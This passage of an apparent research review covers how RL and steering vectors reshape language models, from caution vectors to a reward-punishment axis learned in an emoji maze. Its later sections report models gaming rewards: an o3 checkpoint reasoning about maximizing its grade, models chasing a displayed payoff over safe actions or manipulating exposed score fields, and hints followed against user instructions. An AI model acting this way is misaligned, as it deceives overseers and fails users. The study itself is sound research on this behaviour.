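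To test this, Wang and colleagues trained an add-on at a single layer and recorded its contribution at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. Nearly all pairs of these 40 contributions had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the add-on pushed along almost the same line when the model read naval history as when it chose between options. They ignored the sign, so some of the pushes may have been in the opposite direction, and their size could also vary.

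They then averaged the pushes and applied the logit lens. For the safe model at layer 22, the ten best matches included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", "reductions" and words for reducing in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, but also "clarinet". All the matches were weak, with scores of 0.07 or 0.08, but the agreement between languages suggests that the vector represents a meaning rather than a particular word. The matches at other layers tended to make less sense where fine-tuning that layer had worked less well.

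A steering vector trained from scratch on the same choices did about as well as LoRA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents caution and uses that representation for many purposes, so that pushing the model towards caution changes many behaviours at once. This is close to concept-level generalization. However, the test measured how the models described themselves, not whether they became more careful with, say, a charity's money.

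### Different vectors with the same effect

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they taught Gemma the meaning of code names. In one task the model learned the distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities and had to name the city. In another it learned the outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name and had to describe the function. The researchers trained a vector and added it only where the code name appeared.

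The obvious candidate for the right vector here is the average activation on "London" minus the average on "City 12345". Adding this vector also works, at least in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low similarity to it. In the function task, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in random seed, produced vectors pointing in quite different directions. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to a vector from a LoRA that had learned about Tokyo, they got fragments such as "teger" and "URI".

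Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general reason why this can happen. For a small push, the change in the output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the scores are to each activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ point in different directions but have the same effect, so an experimenter who sees only the behaviour can't tell which one represents the concept.

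They also compared two methods of making vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. The cosine similarities between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet automatic classifiers gave the resulting texts similar ratings. This comparison is weaker evidence than the algebra because it compares two steered models with each other, so two vectors that both had almost no effect would also pass.

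### How much of an RL gain fits in a vector

None of these vectors came from RL. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL can work through vectors alone by freezing four language models and letting RL adjust only one vector per layer. The models earned a reward for putting the correct answer to a maths problem in a marked box. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) repeated this on harder problems, with a Llama model from the first study and a larger Qwen model.

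Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, instead trained a "teacher" with ordinary RL, then trained vectors in the original model to imitate it. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, did the same with image and video generators that other teams had trained with RL. Those generators had been rewarded for correct lettering, the right combination of objects, or pictures that people like. In one image model, the researchers also trained vectors directly on two of these rewards.

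| Study | Models | Tasks | Source of the vectors | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues | Four Qwen and Llama models, 1.5 to 8 billion weights | GSM8K (school maths) | RL | 88–100% |
| Same | Same | MATH (competition maths) | RL | 80–116% |
| Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average of six maths tests | RL | 97%, 96% |
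| Cai and colleagues | Five Qwen-based models, 1.5 to 14 billion weights | Maths, science, code, following instructions | Imitation of an RL teacher | Over 85% on most tasks |
| Meral and colleagues | Six image models | Lettering, objects, preference | Imitation | 90.0–96.3% |
| Same | Two video models | Preference, visual puzzles | Imitation | 111.9%, 89.8% |
| Same | One image model | Lettering, preference | RL | 104.6%, 103.6% |

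The shares in the first three rows follow from the published scores. A share above 100 percent means that the vectors beat ordinary RL.

These are large shares for very small changes. In one image model, the vectors have 0.29 million adjustable numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that produced the original gain. It may also seem odd that a single fixed push can help a model to write whatever words a prompt requests. Meral and colleagues explain this with attention, the step in which each token draws information from others. Suppose that a token in the image gives a share $m$ of its attention to the prompt and the rest to the image. If a vector shifts the "keys" of all the prompt's tokens by $\delta$, the new share $m'$ satisfies

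$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q$ is the image token's "query", the list that attention compares with the keys, and $d$ is its length. The shift $\delta$ is the same everywhere, but $q$ is not, so different parts of the image respond differently. In the real model a further normalization step makes the shift itself vary as well.

Something similar can happen in language models. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector that made Gemma choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. So the two-action model's uniform push applies only to a vector added at the last layer. A vector added at an earlier layer could change what the language model does with money without changing how it handles the grammar exercise.

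### Much of the gain can come from something mundane

The maths results seem to suggest that RL strengthened a concept such as careful reasoning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues lean towards this view, but their evidence from the logit lens is weak. They applied it to the vectors of the Llama Instruct model and asked another language model to sort the best-matching tokens into themes, and a model asked to find themes in 50 tokens will usually find some. Layer 17 yielded words such as "correctness" and "precision", and layer 30 yielded "because", "therefore" and "however". But layer 2 yielded programming terms and names such as "Pelosi" and "Switzerland", which the researchers connect with the people and places in word problems.

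Part of the gain may come simply from learning the answer format. Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.63 percent on the school problems. The grader accepted only answers in the marked box, so the model may have been solving many problems but presenting the answers wrongly.

In the second study, the vectors raised the Llama model's average from 11.7 to 25.8 percent. The untrained model reaches 21.5 percent if it always picks its most likely next token instead of sampling tokens according to their probabilities. This change alone gives about 70 percent of the vectors' gain for the Llama model and about 37 percent for the Qwen model. Much of RL's gain here could therefore come from greater confidence, which Tomihari's analysis predicts for RL in general.

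Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues also trained a vector in only the last layer of the Qwen model, and it achieved about half the gain of full RL. Under the logit lens, the vector best matched the word "To", and its main effect was to make the model begin its answers with that word. When the researchers put "To" at the end of each prompt, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model, the word was "Step". These openings probably lead the model into a worked solution, as in "To find the total, ...". RL had learned a useful way to begin answers, which is hardly a concept like money or success.

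Vectors that work better can be harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues trained vectors at different depths of the Qwen3-4B model. Those in the lower and middle layers recovered most of the RL gain, but the logit lens decoded them into unrelated word fragments, about as diffuse as those from a random vector. From about layer 26, the vectors decoded into clear words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", but they were less effective. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because a fixed vector near the output promotes doubt everywhere, while doubt helps at some points in a solution and hurts at others. The late vectors improved when their strength was allowed to vary from token to token.

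A vector that the logit lens can't read may still have a meaning. The lens shows words that the model is about to write, and a model could use the concept of money to decide on a budget without being about to write "money". But a vector can also be useful without having a meaning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train 13 numbers in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Each number sets the strength of a weight change whose form was partly chosen at random before training. The model's score on school maths rose from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83 percent. Combinations of random matrices are unlikely to line up with a nameable concept. Here too, part of the gain may come from format, because the same model scores 88 percent without this training in another set-up in the paper.

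RL can also strengthen features tied to a format. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model that had learned through RL to call external tools. In a test on 40 prompts, amplifying one internal feature of the trained model made it name a suitable tool 65 percentage points more often. But the features that best distinguished tool use from other text detected the template of a tool call, not a general idea of using tools. The equivalent in the trading game would be a feature that detects lines like "profit so far: $90".

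### Does full RL make the same change?

If adding a vector to the original model reproduces the gain from RL, the vector is sufficient for that gain, but RL that can adjust all the weights might reach the same score in another way. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Cai and colleagues trained successive sets of vectors on science questions, each set perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first set reached 67.5 percent on its own, and the eighth still reached 62.0 percent. If eight perpendicular directions can each produce most of the gain, success with one of them is poor evidence that RL used that one. In the Qwen maths model, however, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues tried perpendicular vectors at two layers, and neither matched the original vector.

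The direction was not entirely arbitrary, though. Cai and colleagues found broadly similar directions whether they trained all of a teacher's weights or only a LoRA. They also trained separate teachers on physics, chemistry, materials and biology. The more similar the vectors for two subjects were, the more training on one subject improved the other, and similarity accounted for 91 percent of the variation in this transfer. This is what one would expect if the directions reflected something the subjects share. However, the comparison covered only six pairs of subjects and concerned the transfer of skill.

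Meral and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that vectors and full RL do the same thing. In the image model, they replaced the prompt representations used by the image tokens with those from the original, unsteered model, and changed nothing else. The steered model kept 20.5 percent of its gain in lettering, and the RL-trained model kept 26.4 percent, so both gains depended on the same path from prompt to image. They also gave the RL-trained model the prompt representations of a steered model. It kept 95.2 percent of its gain when the steering vectors came from the lettering task, but 44.0 percent when they came from the preference task.

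The vectors also reproduced side effects of RL. Ordinary RL on human preferences had reduced colour strength in the pictures to 55 percent of the original level, and the vectors that imitated the resulting model reduced it to 54 percent. Some resemblance is to be expected, though, because these vectors learned from that model's output.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied RL that could change every weight in a language model. They trained two Qwen models on maths, once with RL and once with supervised training on the same data. Then they fitted a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several models at once, to compare the same features before and after training. Supervised training added many new features and dropped some of the original ones, while RL added few and mostly adjusted existing ones. They found the same pattern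 in a Llama model.

The two training methods also affected behaviour differently. RL on maths raised the smaller model's score on common-sense questions from 20.1 to 50.5 percent, while supervised training left it at 19.6 percent. In the larger model, RL left the score almost unchanged at about 76 percent, while supervised training cut it from 77.6 to 30.1 percent.

To find the features behind RL's wider gains, Shi and colleagues took questions from five non-maths tests that the RL-trained model answered correctly and the original did not. They kept the features that RL had made more active on these questions in all five tests, which left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these features off made the RL-trained models miss 14 to 46 percent of the questions. Turning the features up in the original models led to correct answers on 12.5 to 56 percent.

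Switching the features off goes beyond testing sufficiency, because it tests whether the trained model needs them. But the choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The RL-trained model had answered all of them correctly and the original model none, so any disturbance could only lower the RL-trained model's score and raise the original's. Random guessing on four-option questions would get a quarter of them right, which is more than some of the reported gains. The researchers saw changes in the same direction on two further tests. They selected the features by their effect, without interpreting what they represent, so the study supports the view that RL reuses what pretraining built but doesn't identify a concept that RL strengthened.

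Supervised training can also act like a steering vector, since Wang and colleagues' caution vector came from it. Whether the model already has what the task requires may matter more than whether the training is RL or supervised. Gemma already had some notion of caution. By contrast, Meral and colleagues used vectors to imitate supervised training that had taught an image model to draw six fictional people. The vectors recovered only 68 to 83 percent of the gain, and a LoRA of the same size did better.

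### From a sufficient vector to a concept

Suppose a team trains a model on the trading game with RL, then finds that adding a single vector to the original model reproduces the higher profits. Getting from this result to the claim that RL changed the model's attitude to money takes four more steps.

1. The RL-trained model's own activations have moved along this vector.
2. The trained model needs this movement for its new behaviour.
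3. The vector represents money, and not winning, confidence or the habit of starting with "To".
4. The movement also changes what the model does in other situations that involve money.

Wang and colleagues checked the first step for a LoRA by recording its contribution on unrelated text. The same method would work after RL, by running the original and trained models on the same charity budgets and subtracting their activations. But the average difference can be misleading. In the image model trained on lettering, Meral and colleagues found that adding the average change recovered only 21.5 percent of the gain, while vectors trained to imitate the model's output recovered 94.4 percent. Almost all of the useful part was perpendicular to the average.

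In the second step, the team would remove the trained model's movement along the vector and see whether its profits fall. Removing an equally large movement in a random direction would show how much of the fall comes from general damage to the model.

The third step requires a money vector from an independent source, such as the difference of averages over ordinary texts. The team should make this vector before looking at the training results, and compare it with vectors for winning, risk and large numbers made in the same way, since all of these may resemble one another. Low similarity between the trained vector and the money vector would not show that their effects differ, because in Wang and colleagues' study of code names, training found vectors that had the same effect as the obvious one without resembling it.

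The fourth step is a question about the model's behaviour, which reading the vector can't answer. If RL has mainly made the model more confident, its budgets will follow its old preferences more consistently. If RL has moved it towards money, its budgets should favour the reserve over meals, even where the original model clearly preferred meals.

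## Success and failure: the direction that reward recruits even with neutral symbols

The trading game uses many words such as "profit" and "loss", which suggest good and bad outcomes even before training. If RL on the game changes how a model behaves elsewhere, the cause could be those words or the reward itself. To study reward with as little prior meaning as possible, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained language models on a maze made of office-supply emoji. The training connected the maze to a direction in the models' activations that already represented success and failure in general. The little evidence so far suggests that the models did not come to value the rewarded emoji themselves.

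### The maze

Each tile shows one of three emoji: a triangular ruler, a card index or a receipt. Han and colleagues chose emoji with similar emotional associations because of a problem in research on emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model worse in general. The training examples in that research already mean something bad, so it is hard to separate the effect of their meaning from the effect of reward.

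The model receives the maze as text rather than as a picture. On each turn, the text gives the model's coordinates and the emoji to its north, east, south and west, but no score, and the model replies with one letter for its next move. In Africa's *functional-wellbeing*, an independent replication, reaching a ruler emoji gives a reward of 20, reaching a card index gives −10, and each step along the receipts gives −0.1.

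The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with the published code, using mazes of 100 by 100 tiles and groups of 64 rollouts. The average reward rose from −40.1 to −4.4.

Han and colleagues then made two vectors from the trained model's activations. The reward vector is the average over runs that ended on the ruler, minus the average over all other runs. The punishment vector is calculated the same way for runs that ended on the card index. For comparison, they also made both vectors from the model before any maze training.

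### What the two vectors do

In the trained model, the reward and punishment vectors are nearly opposite at the layer where their cosine similarity is lowest (−0.947), but the average over all layers is only −0.210. Under the logit lens, the punishment vector matches words for failure and impossibility, which have no obvious connection with card indexes, and the reward vector shows the opposite pattern.

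The vectors also line up loosely with emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that the main dimension along which their 171 emotion directions differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Han's reward vector falls on the pleasant side of this dimension and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side, while the vectors from the original model show little of this pattern. *Do bots feel bad?* reports a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the reward-punishment axis and the pleasantness axis. Pleasantness therefore accounts for only about 1.4 percent (0.12 squared) of the reward-punishment axis's squared length, and most of what separates rewarded from punished runs is something else.

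Han and colleagues next added the vectors to the model's activations during tasks unrelated to mazes. With the punishment vector, the model wrote more negative text, reported less confidence in its answers, refused more harmless requests and backtracked excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects, and it raised the model's confidence whether or not its answers were right.

Steering can produce effects that don't occur in a model's normal operation, so the last test didn't use it. Han and colleagues measured the model's activity along the two vectors while it answered mathematics questions and general-knowledge questions from a standard test called MMLU. The reward vector was more active on correct answers and the punishment vector on incorrect ones. This held among answers given with similar confidence, an important check because RL tends to make models more confident.

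Han and colleagues call the line between the two vectors a functional welfare axis, meaning the model's internal estimate of its success or failure in reaching its goals.

### Are the vectors opposite by construction?

In a public discussion of the paper, a reader questioned how the vectors were made, because each one subtracts a pool of runs that includes the other outcome. If all runs ended on a ruler or a card index, the reward vector would be the ruler average minus the card-index average and the punishment vector would be the reverse, so their cosine similarity would be −1 whatever the model had learned. Han replied that the pool includes runs ending on a receipt mainly to avoid this.

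The receipt runs reduce the problem without removing it. Let $g$, $m$ and $p$ be the average activations for runs ending on the ruler, the card index and the receipt, and let $c$ be the mean of the three. If the pool gives its two groups equal weight, then

$$v_{\text{reward}} = g - \tfrac{1}{2}(m+p) = \tfrac{3}{2}(g-c), \qquad v_{\text{punish}} = m - \tfrac{1}{2}(g+p) = \tfrac{3}{2}(m-c)$$

The reward and punishment vectors start from the same centre. If the three averages were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, the cosine similarity between these vectors would be −0.5, even though this arrangement doesn't make reward the opposite of punishment. The similarity approaches −1 as the receipt average moves towards a point between the other two.

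Han also tried subtracting only the receipt average, and the resulting vectors, $g-p$ and $m-p$, still pointed in opposing directions. An equilateral triangle would give a cosine of +0.5 here, so the subtraction alone can't explain the opposition. Han describes the arrangement as somewhat more like a triangle than a straight line, with the receipt runs between the others.

Because the method pushes the cosine similarity down, the change during training is more informative than the final value. The two replications provide some figures:

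| Replication | Model | Measure | Before or early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, published code | Qwen3-4B | Lowest layer | −0.573 | −0.948 |
| Li and colleagues, settings from the paper's appendix | Qwen3-4B | Lowest layer | −0.573 | −0.694 |
| Africa | Qwen3-14B | Average of late layers | +0.15 | −0.86 |
| Africa | Qwen3-4B | Average of late layers | – | −0.54 |
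| Africa | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of late layers | – | +0.09 |

The starting value of −0.573 is close to what three unrelated groups would give. Africa prefers late layers because the early ones mostly encode that a ruler and a card index are different emoji, which makes the vectors look opposed in every model. Li and colleagues measured −0.948 in layer 35, near the model's output, so this explanation doesn't fit their result.

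The vectors became most opposed in models that learned the maze well, which the Llama model did not. In the second run by Li and colleagues, the average reward reached only −19.7, compared with −4.4 in the first. A model that hasn't learned which emoji is rewarded is unlikely to represent one as success and the other as failure. Still, the difference between the two runs came from the batch size and training schedule, so the strength of the effect depends on details unrelated to meaning.

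### What the controls rule out

Han and colleagues ran a series of controls to test other explanations, such as that the ruler had a pleasant association they had overlooked or that the vectors captured a peculiarity of the Qwen model.

| Control | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the emoji that was punished, and punish the one that was rewarded | Same effects | Existing associations of the ruler or the card index |
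| Measure activity along the vectors while the original model walks the maze | No link with maze outcomes | Vectors that merely detect the emoji |
| Add the trained model's vectors to the original model | Same effects | A direction that maze training created |
| Use models with pretraining only | Effects appear | A direction that comes from training as an assistant |
| Change the model's size or family, the RL algorithm, or LoRA to full fine-tuning | Effects hold | A quirk of one model or method |
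| Replace RL with supervised fine-tuning | Effects largely persist | A direction that only RL can recruit |

Swapping which symbol was rewarded is the most important control for the claim about neutral symbols. If the ruler already had good associations, rewarding the card index instead should have weakened or reversed the effects. It did neither, so the reward vector's meaning comes from what training rewarded.

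When Han and colleagues added the vectors to the original model, which had never been trained on the maze, its tone, confidence, backtracking and refusals changed in the same way, so a direction with these effects must already exist in that model. Before training, however, activity along this direction did not depend on whether the model reached a ruler. Training recruited the direction, which the model already used for other kinds of success and failure, by moving the representation of maze outcomes onto it. The effects also appear in models with pretraining only, so the direction probably comes from text, which often describes things going well or badly.

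The supervised control weakens any claim that the effect is specific to RL. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so if the maze still becomes connected to success and failure, a numerical reward can't be essential. Under both methods, the model learns to head for one emoji and avoid another. Perhaps the direction tracks whether the model is achieving what it has learned to do, however it learned it. The effects "largely" persisted, so RL may still add something, but the result fits the pattern of Wang and colleagues' vector for caution, which also came from supervised training.

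### Does the trained model use the direction?

To test whether the model normally relies on the direction, Li and colleagues removed it and looked for changes in behaviour. They did this before and after maze RL, in a smaller maze where a wind carries the model onto a tile worth +15 or −15. In some runs, the text announces the wind three moves ahead and names the tile. The prompt also states what each symbol is worth, so even the original model can tell a good announcement from a bad one.

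The direction is a vector made from the difference between good and bad outcomes. Adding it to the original model changed 3.8 percent of moves, while random vectors of the same size changed at most 1 percent. Removing it at three layers reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements by only 2 percent in the original model, but by 19 percent after maze RL.

After RL, the direction also carried more information about future reward. Li and colleagues used the model's position, the turn and similar facts to predict the remaining reward, then added the direction as another predictor. The direction contributed about 3 percent of what the full prediction explained in the original model and about 38 percent after RL.

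These are the best signs so far that RL can make a model's behaviour depend on a concept from pretraining. But the dependence is partial, and the evidence comes from one training run, on the task the model was trained for. It doesn't show that training made the model rely more on the direction in other tasks, such as giving advice or writing a budget.

The same experiment shows that the direction is more than a measure of how good an outcome is, because it also depends on whether an announcement came first. Li and colleagues fitted the direction on announced runs and tested whether it could tell good outcomes from bad ones in unannounced runs, where the text still stated the gain or loss. It kept only 24 percent of its above-chance accuracy in the original model and 40 percent after RL. Changing the wording mattered much less. A direction fitted on scores written as numbers and tested on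 scores written as sentences kept 87 percent of its above-chance accuracy before RL and 97 percent after.

So the direction depends on both the outcome and how the model found out about it. This objection is weaker against the vectors that Han and colleagues' own method produces. Before training, 22 percent of the difference between those vectors remained when the runs changed from announced to unannounced. After training, 75 percent remained.

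### The word "welfare"

Han and colleagues call this welfare "functional" because the model behaves as if things were going well or badly for its goals. They make no claim about whether it experiences enjoyment or suffering.

*Do bots feel bad?* accepts that the axis has some features of pleasure and displeasure. The axis has a positive and a negative side, varies in strength, and becomes active without anyone asking the model how it is doing. But a belief that things are going well would also have these features, and so would a representation of how a fictional character is faring. A person can know they got something they strongly wanted and feel little pleasure, and an actor can keep track of a wounded character's pain without being hurt.

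One way to tell pleasure from a belief about success is to look at what the state motivates. Pleasant states normally lead to doing more of whatever caused them, and unpleasant ones to doing less. *Do bots feel bad?* finds little evidence of this in the experiments so far. Refusing requests and writing gloomy text are not attempts to make a bad state stop, though people associate them with feeling bad.

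If the model represents whether a task is going well, and RL connects new outcomes to that representation, this could affect how its behaviour generalizes, even if the representation involves no emotion.

### General success or a liking for rulers

The model could have learned from the maze that reaching the ruler counts as success, just as getting a sum right does. Or it could have learned to value rulers themselves, and would then also favour them in a shop or a story. The rewarded concept itself would change the model's behaviour outside training only in the second case.

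The steering results don't show that the model values rulers. Han's vectors describe the difference between rewarded and punished runs inside the trained model, not the overall change made by training, which the vectors in the earlier studies of maths problems were meant to reproduce. The changes in tone, confidence and refusals appeared when the researchers added a vector, so a maze-trained model without one might write about as cheerfully as it did before training.

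In the same discussion, the reader asked whether the trained model regards itself as seeking or valuing the rewarded emoji. Han had written some of the test questions with this in mind, but found the answers unclear and left the analysis out of the paper. Han thinks it was a null result and that the model does not "like" the emoji out of distribution, but added that the team had not studied the question rigorously.

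This counts against the simplest account of spread, in which rewarding anything makes a model favour it everywhere. But the evidence is weak, because a higher score for "north" need not affect how the model evaluates rulers, just as a higher score for "invest" need not affect a choice between "approve" and "reject". A better test would give the swapped models a choice, for instance between two folders marked with the two emoji. If the model rewarded for rulers picks the ruler folder more often than the one rewarded for card indexes, training has changed what it favours, since any shared initial preference for rulers cancels out.

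Models can attach value to an arbitrary label, at least within a single conversation. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They made a steering vector from first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. They added the vector only while the model processed the passages about one zone, then switched it off and asked the model which zone it preferred. The visible text was the same in every condition. The vector could still affect the answer because a model stores the results of its computations on earlier text in a cache and uses them when it writes the next word.

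A positive vector made the model more likely to choose the zone it had been applied to, and a negative one made it less likely. The effect was robust in five of seven models. It was about as strong when the passages described another person's visit, and it carried over to predictions about what a third person would choose. The models therefore seem to have represented the zone as a good or bad place, rather than recalling feelings of their own.

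This is close to valuing the ruler, but it was produced by steering, without any change to the weights. It may also require a kind of training that the maze doesn't provide. In one family of models, Berg and Kaiser found hardly any effect after pretraining and only a small one after supervised fine-tuning. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Han's axis already had its effects in models that had only been pretrained. Together, the studies suggest that a model gets its sense of good and bad from text and later learns to use it to make choices. But the vectors were made differently, so they may not represent the same thing.

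Models also don't seem to generally pursue a good state. When Berg and Kaiser gave one model a tool for steering itself, it often removed a negative vector, and did so more often than it removed random ones, but it showed no tendency to switch on a positive one.

The null result for rulers may be weak evidence about money. Rulers have almost nothing to do with success in ordinary text, but people constantly write about money as something to gain and fear losing. A model trained on the trading game therefore starts out connecting money with success, and the maze was designed to exclude that kind of connection.

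Based on the maze result, a copy of the model trained on the control version of the trading game, in which a made-up word replaces "profit", would probably connect its task to the success direction too. If both copies become more confident or refuse fewer requests, the likely cause is success in general. To isolate the effect of money, an experimenter could give both copies two charity budgets, one with a large reserve and one with more meals, and measure activity along the success direction. If the large reserve raises this activity more in the copy trained on "profit", training has made money itself count as success.

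## Money, points, score and grade: what tests of the words show

The words money, points, score and grade are already linked to success, unlike the emoji in the maze. They are also related to one another, so training on one might change how a model responds to the others. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this, which would reward a model for behaviour tied to one of the words and then try the other three. The closest study trained models on money tasks and found that they followed a displayed payoff in new settings. Other experiments changed the words in a prompt, or compared a model's activations in several betting games.

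### How the four words differ

People use all four words for amounts that are usually good to increase, but the concepts differ in other ways. Money can buy things, while points normally count only within a game. A score sums up how well someone did. A grade does too, but it also implies that a teacher or examiner decided on it.

| | Can be spent | Matters after the task | Rates a performance | Implies a judge |
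|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Points | Rarely | Rarely | Often | No |
| Score | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Grade | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There are exceptions, since airline points buy flights and golfers want a low score.

The differences lead to different predictions. If training on the trading game strengthens the concept of something to spend, the change should reach gift vouchers more easily than exam grades. If it strengthens the concept of having done well, the change should reach scores and grades too. And if the model has only learned to make a number go up, it should do the same with a unit it has never seen.

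A model doesn't always distinguish between these words. OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of a checkpoint, or saved copy, of o3 from late in an RL run that came before any safety training. In one excerpt, the model had to give a safety board a copy of survey answers it had submitted privately. It wrote about maximizing the final reward, wanting to pass and caring only about its grade. The researchers remark that it used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably.

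This is a single example, but the same research also found that some words changed meaning during RL. Early in the run, the model rarely used "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario that monitors or rates its answers. So two words that are far apart in the model before RL may be closer afterwards, and measuring their overlap before training could miss this.

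### Training on a visible payoff

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used RL to train models in an artificial environment called MoneyWorld, where a model can see its own payoff as it works, much as an agent running a shop might see its balance. After training, the models chased the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task in new kinds of tasks. When Che and Wu rewrote the display, the models followed the new version. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest.

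The training tasks were harmless and unrelated to safety. Yet whenever a dashboard showed a reward for an unsafe action, a trained model gave up a safe action that it otherwise always took. It went back to the safe action when the researchers hid the dashboard. They found the same effect in models of different sizes and families.

This is the best evidence so far that RL on money tasks can change behaviour in situations that have little to do with them. It is less clear that the concept of money caused the change. The models may have come to value money, or they may have learned to choose whichever action a payoff display shows as earning more. The return to safe behaviour fits the second explanation better, though a model that valued money would also have less reason to choose the unsafe action if it no longer knew that the action paid. An experimenter could test between the two explanations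 by removing the dashboard and mentioning in an ordinary sentence that the unsafe action earns more.

The models that never saw the display are a useful control, but they lacked the whole display, not just its unit, so a display in points might have had the same effect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models can learn to manipulate a score field that their environment leaves exposed, which makes this more plausible. In some of its test environments, the models took such shortcuts more often while their normal performance stayed the same or improved.

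RL on a payoff can also affect how a model treats other people. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximize its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent was cooperative, so the model learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split a sum with another, and in two psychological tests of social preferences and narcissism.

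These tests are quite unlike the training game, so the change was broad. But a model that defects increases its own payoff, beats its opponent and exploits a partner who trusts it, all at the same time. Any of these could have carried over to the Dictator Game, whatever unit the payoffs were in.

### Renaming the reward field

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment that swapped the words in a very short task given to checkpoints from the RL run of o3. The user asks for one kind of number, while a labelled field in the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The researchers measured how often the model gave an odd number, which they call the gaming rate. As RL went on, the model followed the hint more often and the instruction less often.

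Whether the model followed the hint depended on the name of the field. When the researchers kept the hint but renamed the field, the model increasingly followed fields named "score" or "grade" over the course of training. It didn't follow the hint when the field was named "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". So the model wasn't using every hint it found. The researchers ran this test to check an explanation unrelated to reward, that the model might assume any conspicuous hint in such a short prompt is there to be used. They compare this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later.

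The researchers also paraphrased the instructions. The wording greatly affected the gaming rate, but with every wording the late checkpoint gamed more often than both the early checkpoint and the released version of o3. The increase during RL therefore doesn't depend on a particular phrasing.

These results fit concept-level generalization, because "score" and "grade" are close to "reward" in meaning, and their spelling is too different from it to explain the response. But the results don't show that the effect of training on one word spread to another. The RL run was used to develop a commercial model and included many kinds of tasks, some of which may well have mentioned scores and grades. If so, the model could have learned to respond to each word separately. A test of whether the effect spreads needs at least one word that was absent from the rewarded tasks.

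The results for "cost" and "loss" are also less informative than they look. If odd numbers carry a cost and the user wants an even number, the model can avoid the cost and obey the user with the same answer. A model that ignored the field would give that answer too. A more informative test would attach the cost to the number the user requested. A model that treats a cost as the opposite of a reward should then disobey the user to avoid it.

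Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that experiments of this kind are unreliable as measurements, because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. Using a different method, they found that over the same RL run the model increasingly sided with what it believed graders reward, so "score" and "grade" may have mattered mainly as clues about a grader.

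### The odd one out: "evaluation"

The post lists "evaluation" with "cost" and "loss" as names that make the hint negative, but an evaluation, unlike a cost or a loss, can be favourable. "Evaluation" also seems closer in meaning to "score" and "grade" than either of them is to "money", since all three concern judging how well somebody did. If rewarded behaviour simply spread to related concepts, the model should have followed "evaluation" too.

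Perhaps the word must be related and also name something that is good to have more of. A student can want a higher score or a better grade, but hardly "more evaluation", because the word usually refers to the process of judging rather than its result. On this account, RL strengthened the concept of a desirable quantity, and "evaluation" falls outside that concept, as "examination" would. Renaming the field "evaluation result" or adding "higher is better" should then restore the effect.

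The word could also have made the model respond as if it were being tested. In machine learning, an evaluation is a test of a model, often of whether it behaves well, and in such a test the model might treat obeying the user as the right answer. A variant of the prompt could check this by calling the field "score" and saying in a separate sentence that the task is an evaluation. If this explanation is right, the model should then ignore the score as well. OpenAI notes that models may use the concepts of evaluation and training somewhat interchangeably, which counts against this explanation.

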